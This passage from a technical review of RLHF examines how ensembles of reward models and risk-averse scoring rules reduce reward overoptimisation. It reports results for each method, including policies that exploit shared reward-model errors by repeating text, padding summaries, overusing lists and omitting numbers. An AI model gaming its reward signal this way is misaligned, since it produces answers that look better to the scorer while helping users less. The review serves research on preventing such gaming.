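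The experiments used two optimisation methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, with n up to 12,500. PPO, a policy gradient method, changes the language model itself. With best-of-n and noisy labels, the ensemble mean still led to overoptimisation, while the minimum and the variance penalty did not. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, but stopping it also required a small reference penalty, b = 0.01. A single reward model required b = 0.2, which significantly reduced performance.

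The gold score improved by up to about 75%, but a percentage change in a learned score depends on where its zero lies, so win rates are easier to interpret. The next table gives results with noisy labels, as the share of prompts on which a policy optimised against each ensemble gave a better answer than one optimised against a single reward model.

| Size of each reward model | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
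|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Under best-of-n, plain averaging accounts for most of the gain over 50%. Under PPO, the variance penalty adds another 7 or 8 points, though the standard deviations across the single models are 3 to 4 points. Consistent with this, when labels were noisy, the variance across the ensemble grew about 2.5 times during PPO training on the mean but only by about 20% with a variance penalty.

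The answers themselves are less reassuring. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model repeated for a whole paragraph that the airport was a major hub. The two policies trained with the cautious rules avoided the repetition but gave the wrong location, with one putting the airport 43 miles away and the other 70 miles east of the city.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained on real annotations instead of gold labels and reached a more negative conclusion. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, then turned each copy into five reward models, so they could compare ensembles whose members share pretraining with ensembles whose members don't. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data, but two with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about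 which of 16 answers was best.

Using more diverse reward models helped more than combining their scores cautiously. On a summarisation task with best-of-64 sampling and the largest reward models, the outputs chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy on 85.3% of prompts. Averaging the scores of five models raised this to 87.3% when they shared pretraining and 90.0% when they were pretrained separately. With the separately pretrained models, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gave 89.5%, and taking the minimum gave 88.3%. These cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only with smaller reward models.

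The PPO results also show what the reference penalty contributes. In these results, the smallest reward models guided the training, and a larger reward model scored quality on a helpful-dialogue task.

| Reference penalty b | Single model | Mean, shared pretraining | Mean, separate pretraining | Mean minus standard deviation, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 0.64 |
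| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Most of the diverse ensemble's large apparent gain over a single model at b = 0.025 arises because that penalty is too weak for the single model, which reaches 1.43 at b = 0.1. A plain mean has the best score in the table, 1.75. Subtracting the standard deviation helped a little when the ensemble members shared their pretraining, raising the score from 0.04 to 0.24 in the first row, but lowered the scores when the members did not.

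### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five faults that the ensembles failed to prevent. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with 8% in the human data, where lists were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which avoids numerical errors. In each case, all the reward models scored the change as an improvement.

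A penalty on disagreement cannot detect an error that all ensemble members share. If every member overrates an answer by 3 points, the mean, minimum, quantiles, CVaR and entropic score all rise by 3, and the variance stays the same. This follows from translation invariance, the axiom that a sure gain counts in full, because a shared error affects the scores in the same way as a sure gain. Increasing λ or decreasing α or β makes no difference. In Bayesian terms, the true reward function lies outside the posterior, as in the example of the delivery robot whose designer forgot the playground.

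Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the agreement arises because training pushes the policy towards answers unlike any in the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Ensembles underestimate uncertainty for these answers, though they estimate it well for answers that the data leave ambiguous. The reference penalty still works on unfamiliar answers because it depends on how far the policy has moved, not on whether the reward models disagree. However, it also holds back real improvements.

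### Low quantiles and disagreement between people

A reward distribution can also be spread out because people want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data. They prove that when there is hidden context, ordinary reward learning ranks answers by Borda count, the average probability of beating another answer, and that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. The "mean reward" in RLHF is therefore not necessarily an average over what people want.

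They trained a reward model to output a distribution of scores for each answer, then ranked answers by the distribution's 0.01 quantile, which is a value-at-risk (VaR). Half of the comparisons in their training data were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, with no labels to distinguish them. They measured how often the model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to elicit harmful answers.

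| Reward model | Harmful answer scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over fixed score levels, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same distribution, 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the second and third rows, which use the same model and differ only in the criterion. The rate falls by more than half with no loss of accuracy. But Siththaranjan and colleagues only measured which answers the reward model scored higher. They did not train a policy on it, so the test omits the search for the reward model's errors that causes overoptimisation.

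This spread would remain with unlimited data, so using a low quantile protects the people who dislike an answer most. Whether it protects the right people depends on which response is scored as zero. In one of the paper's examples, a college admissions assistant can mention a grant for low-income students, which helps a minority greatly and slightly bothers everyone else. Suppose the minority is 20% of users and gains 10 points, while the others lose 1. If silence is scored as zero, the low quantile of mentioning the grant is −1, so the assistant stays silent. If mentioning the grant is scored as zero, the low quantile of silence is −10, so the assistant mentions it.

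Dorka (2024) trained a risk-averse policy in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*. The reward model, built on a model with 8 billion parameters, estimates 19 quantiles of the reward, from 0.05 to 0.95. The training reward is the average of −exp(−λr) over the 19 estimates, where r is the estimated value of each quantile. This is an exponential utility, which ranks answers as the entropic criterion does, although Hahami and colleagues describe it as optimising the lower quantiles. Compared with a policy trained on the mean, the risk-averse policy ended with higher values for the quantiles from 0.05 to 0.25 and a similar mean.

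That result has two weaknesses. The same reward model was used for training and evaluation, so the evaluation would not reveal its errors. Also, −exp(−λr) is curved even when there is no uncertainty, which makes improving a bad answer worth more than improving a good one. Training a third policy on the same function of the mean reward would isolate the effect of the spread.

### One formula for the aggregation rules

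These methods first appeared as separate heuristics. In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues derived the three ensemble rules from the entropic criterion. The criterion approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks to zero. For normally distributed scores, it exactly equals the variance-penalty rule with λ = 1/(2β).

They also derive a formula with the opposite sign. If one treats RLHF as Bayesian inference and averages over the uncertain reward, the result is

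β · log E[exp(r/β)]

which is higher than the mean. At β = 1, the padded answer scores 3.43 on this formula and 0.72 on the cautious one, while the plain answer scores about 1 on both. Uncertainty alone therefore does not justify caution. The cautious sign comes from assuming an opponent, a reasonable stand-in for a training process that seeks out errors.

Hahami and colleagues set λ without tuning by letting β equal b, the weight of the reference penalty. They do this "for simplicity" and acknowledge that the two play different roles. With b = 0.01, as in the best runs of Coste and colleagues, λ would be 50, a hundred times the 0.5 used in those runs. Even the plain answer, on which the five models nearly agree, would then score 1.0 − 50 × 0.02 = 0, well below its lowest individual score of 0.8. The exact entropic formula gives 0.82, almost the same as taking the minimum. The default therefore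 needs testing before anyone relies on it, since the paper's argument is theoretical.

The variance is also hard to estimate. For normally distributed scores, the relative error of a variance estimated from K models is √(2/(K − 1)), which is about 71% for K = 5. Nine times in ten, the estimate is between 0.18 and 2.4 times the true variance. Reducing the error to 20% would take 51 models. Training makes the problem worse because it favours answers whose variance is underestimated, just as Markowitz's optimiser favours securities with underestimated risks.

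### A separate zero for every prompt

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt determine only the differences between their scores. A reward model could add 4 points to the score of every answer to one prompt and fit the data equally well. Two reward models can therefore rank the answers to each prompt identically but give them very different scores.

As with the delivery robot, such a constant cannot change which answer has the highest mean, but it can change the choice under the cautious rules. Suppose one reward model scores a plain answer 1 and a padded answer 3, while a second model scores them 1 and 0. The plain answer has the higher minimum, 1 against 0. Now add 4 to both of the second model's scores, which become 5 for the plain answer and 4 for the padded one. The padded answer then has the higher minimum, 3 against 1, and only the first model affects the choice, because it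 gives the lower score to both answers. The variance of the plain answer rises from 0 to 4, while that of the padded answer falls from 2.25 to 0.25, so the padded answer now also does better under a variance penalty.

Eisenstein and colleagues correct for this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. In effect, the baseline becomes the average score of the answers that people compared. *RewardUQ* (2026) uses the same correction and calls it crucial but often overlooked. Without it, the ensemble's standard deviation can be large merely because the models' baselines differ.

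Each reward model's scores need to be centred separately before they are combined. GRPO, a training method now widely used, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. This normalisation comes too late if the ensemble's scores have already been reduced to a single minimum.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Much of the later work has aimed to reduce the compute needed for uncertainty estimates. An ensemble of five full reward models needs five passes to score each answer, and pretraining each model separately takes far more compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three small output layers on one shared model and reduced overoptimisation compared with ordinary PPO. It justified using three by citing Coste and colleagues as having found no gain from more, although they had reported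 a noticeable gap between three members and four. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews later work, including a comparison which found that ensembles of LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights added throughout a model, resist reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers. Other researchers average the parameters of several reward models into one, which takes little compute to run but removes the disagreement that a cautious rule needs.

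*RewardUQ* compares the uncertainty estimates of four methods: an ensemble of output layers, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, random dropout of units when the model runs, and a Bayesian final layer. A good method should be accurate and calibrated, meaning that when it gives an 80% probability that people will prefer the first answer, they do so about 80% of the time. The four methods were similarly well calibrated on a standard benchmark, and none was consistently best. The size of the underlying model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Starting from a model already tuned on 26 million comparisons helped considerably, especially for the two methods that leave the underlying model fixed. Making the model larger brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

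The Bayesian final layer ranked highest in most settings. Its uncertainty is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where z is the model's internal description of the answer and H adds up the differences between compared answers in the training data. The uncertainty grows when an answer has features that the comparisons barely covered. Because it does not depend on disagreement between models, it could flag an unusual answer that every member of an ensemble would overrate. *RewardUQ* trained no policies, so it does not show whether the method flags such answers once a policy starts to exploit the reward model.

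*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) modifies GRPO to reduce the influence of uncertain rewards. In the paper's example of the problem, a bloated answer gets a spurious score of 20 in a group whose average is 9. After standardisation, that score becomes +1.66, while a good answer's score of 8 becomes −0.15. The proposed method estimates an interval for each reward and shrinks an answer's standardised score towards zero when the interval is wide. This differs from risk aversion because it reduces the penalty on an uncertain answer with a low score, whereas risk aversion would increase it.

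Pan and colleagues report less reward hacking in their abstract, but their published results cover only prediction on fixed datasets. For the half of the answers that each method rated most certain, their model explained 0.543 of the variation in rewards on one dataset, compared with 0.527 for the best rival, 0.794 compared with 0.770 on another, and 0.985 compared with 0.955 on a third. They leave broader tests of training for later and note that the intervals could become unreliable if the policy's answers shift a lot, which is the situation a cautious rule has to handle.

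Hahami and colleagues list other recent approaches, including reward models fine-tuned to be pessimistic, pessimistic objectives for the policy, and a method that sends uncertain cases to a stronger language model to judge. The last method resembles asking the designer, with the advantage that the stronger model may not make the same errors as the ensemble.

### An experiment to separate the effects

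When a cautious ensemble beats a single reward model, there are at least three possible reasons. Averaging cancels some individual errors, the penalty steers the policy away from doubtful answers, or the penalty merely weakens the push for reward, as a larger b would. To tell them apart, an experiment would train policies on the same five centred reward models with these rewards:

- each model's score alone
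- the mean of the five
- the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance
- the mean minus λ times the variance of a randomly chosen other answer to the same prompt.

The last reward is a control that subtracts penalties of the same typical size but does not apply them to the answers that caused the disagreement. If it worked as well as the real variance penalty, the benefit would be unrelated to uncertainty.

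Each reward needs its own search over b, on prompts separate from those used in the final comparison. The gap between a single reward model and the mean would then measure the value of averaging, and the gap between the mean and the cautious rules would measure the value of risk aversion. Comparing policies at equal divergence from the reference would show whether a rule leads to better answers or just keeps the policy closer to the reference.

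People, or at least a model trained on different data, should judge the results, since a judge trained on the same comparisons may share the ensemble's errors. Researchers should report the quality of the worst 5% of answers as well as the average, since the average alone can make caution look worse than it is.
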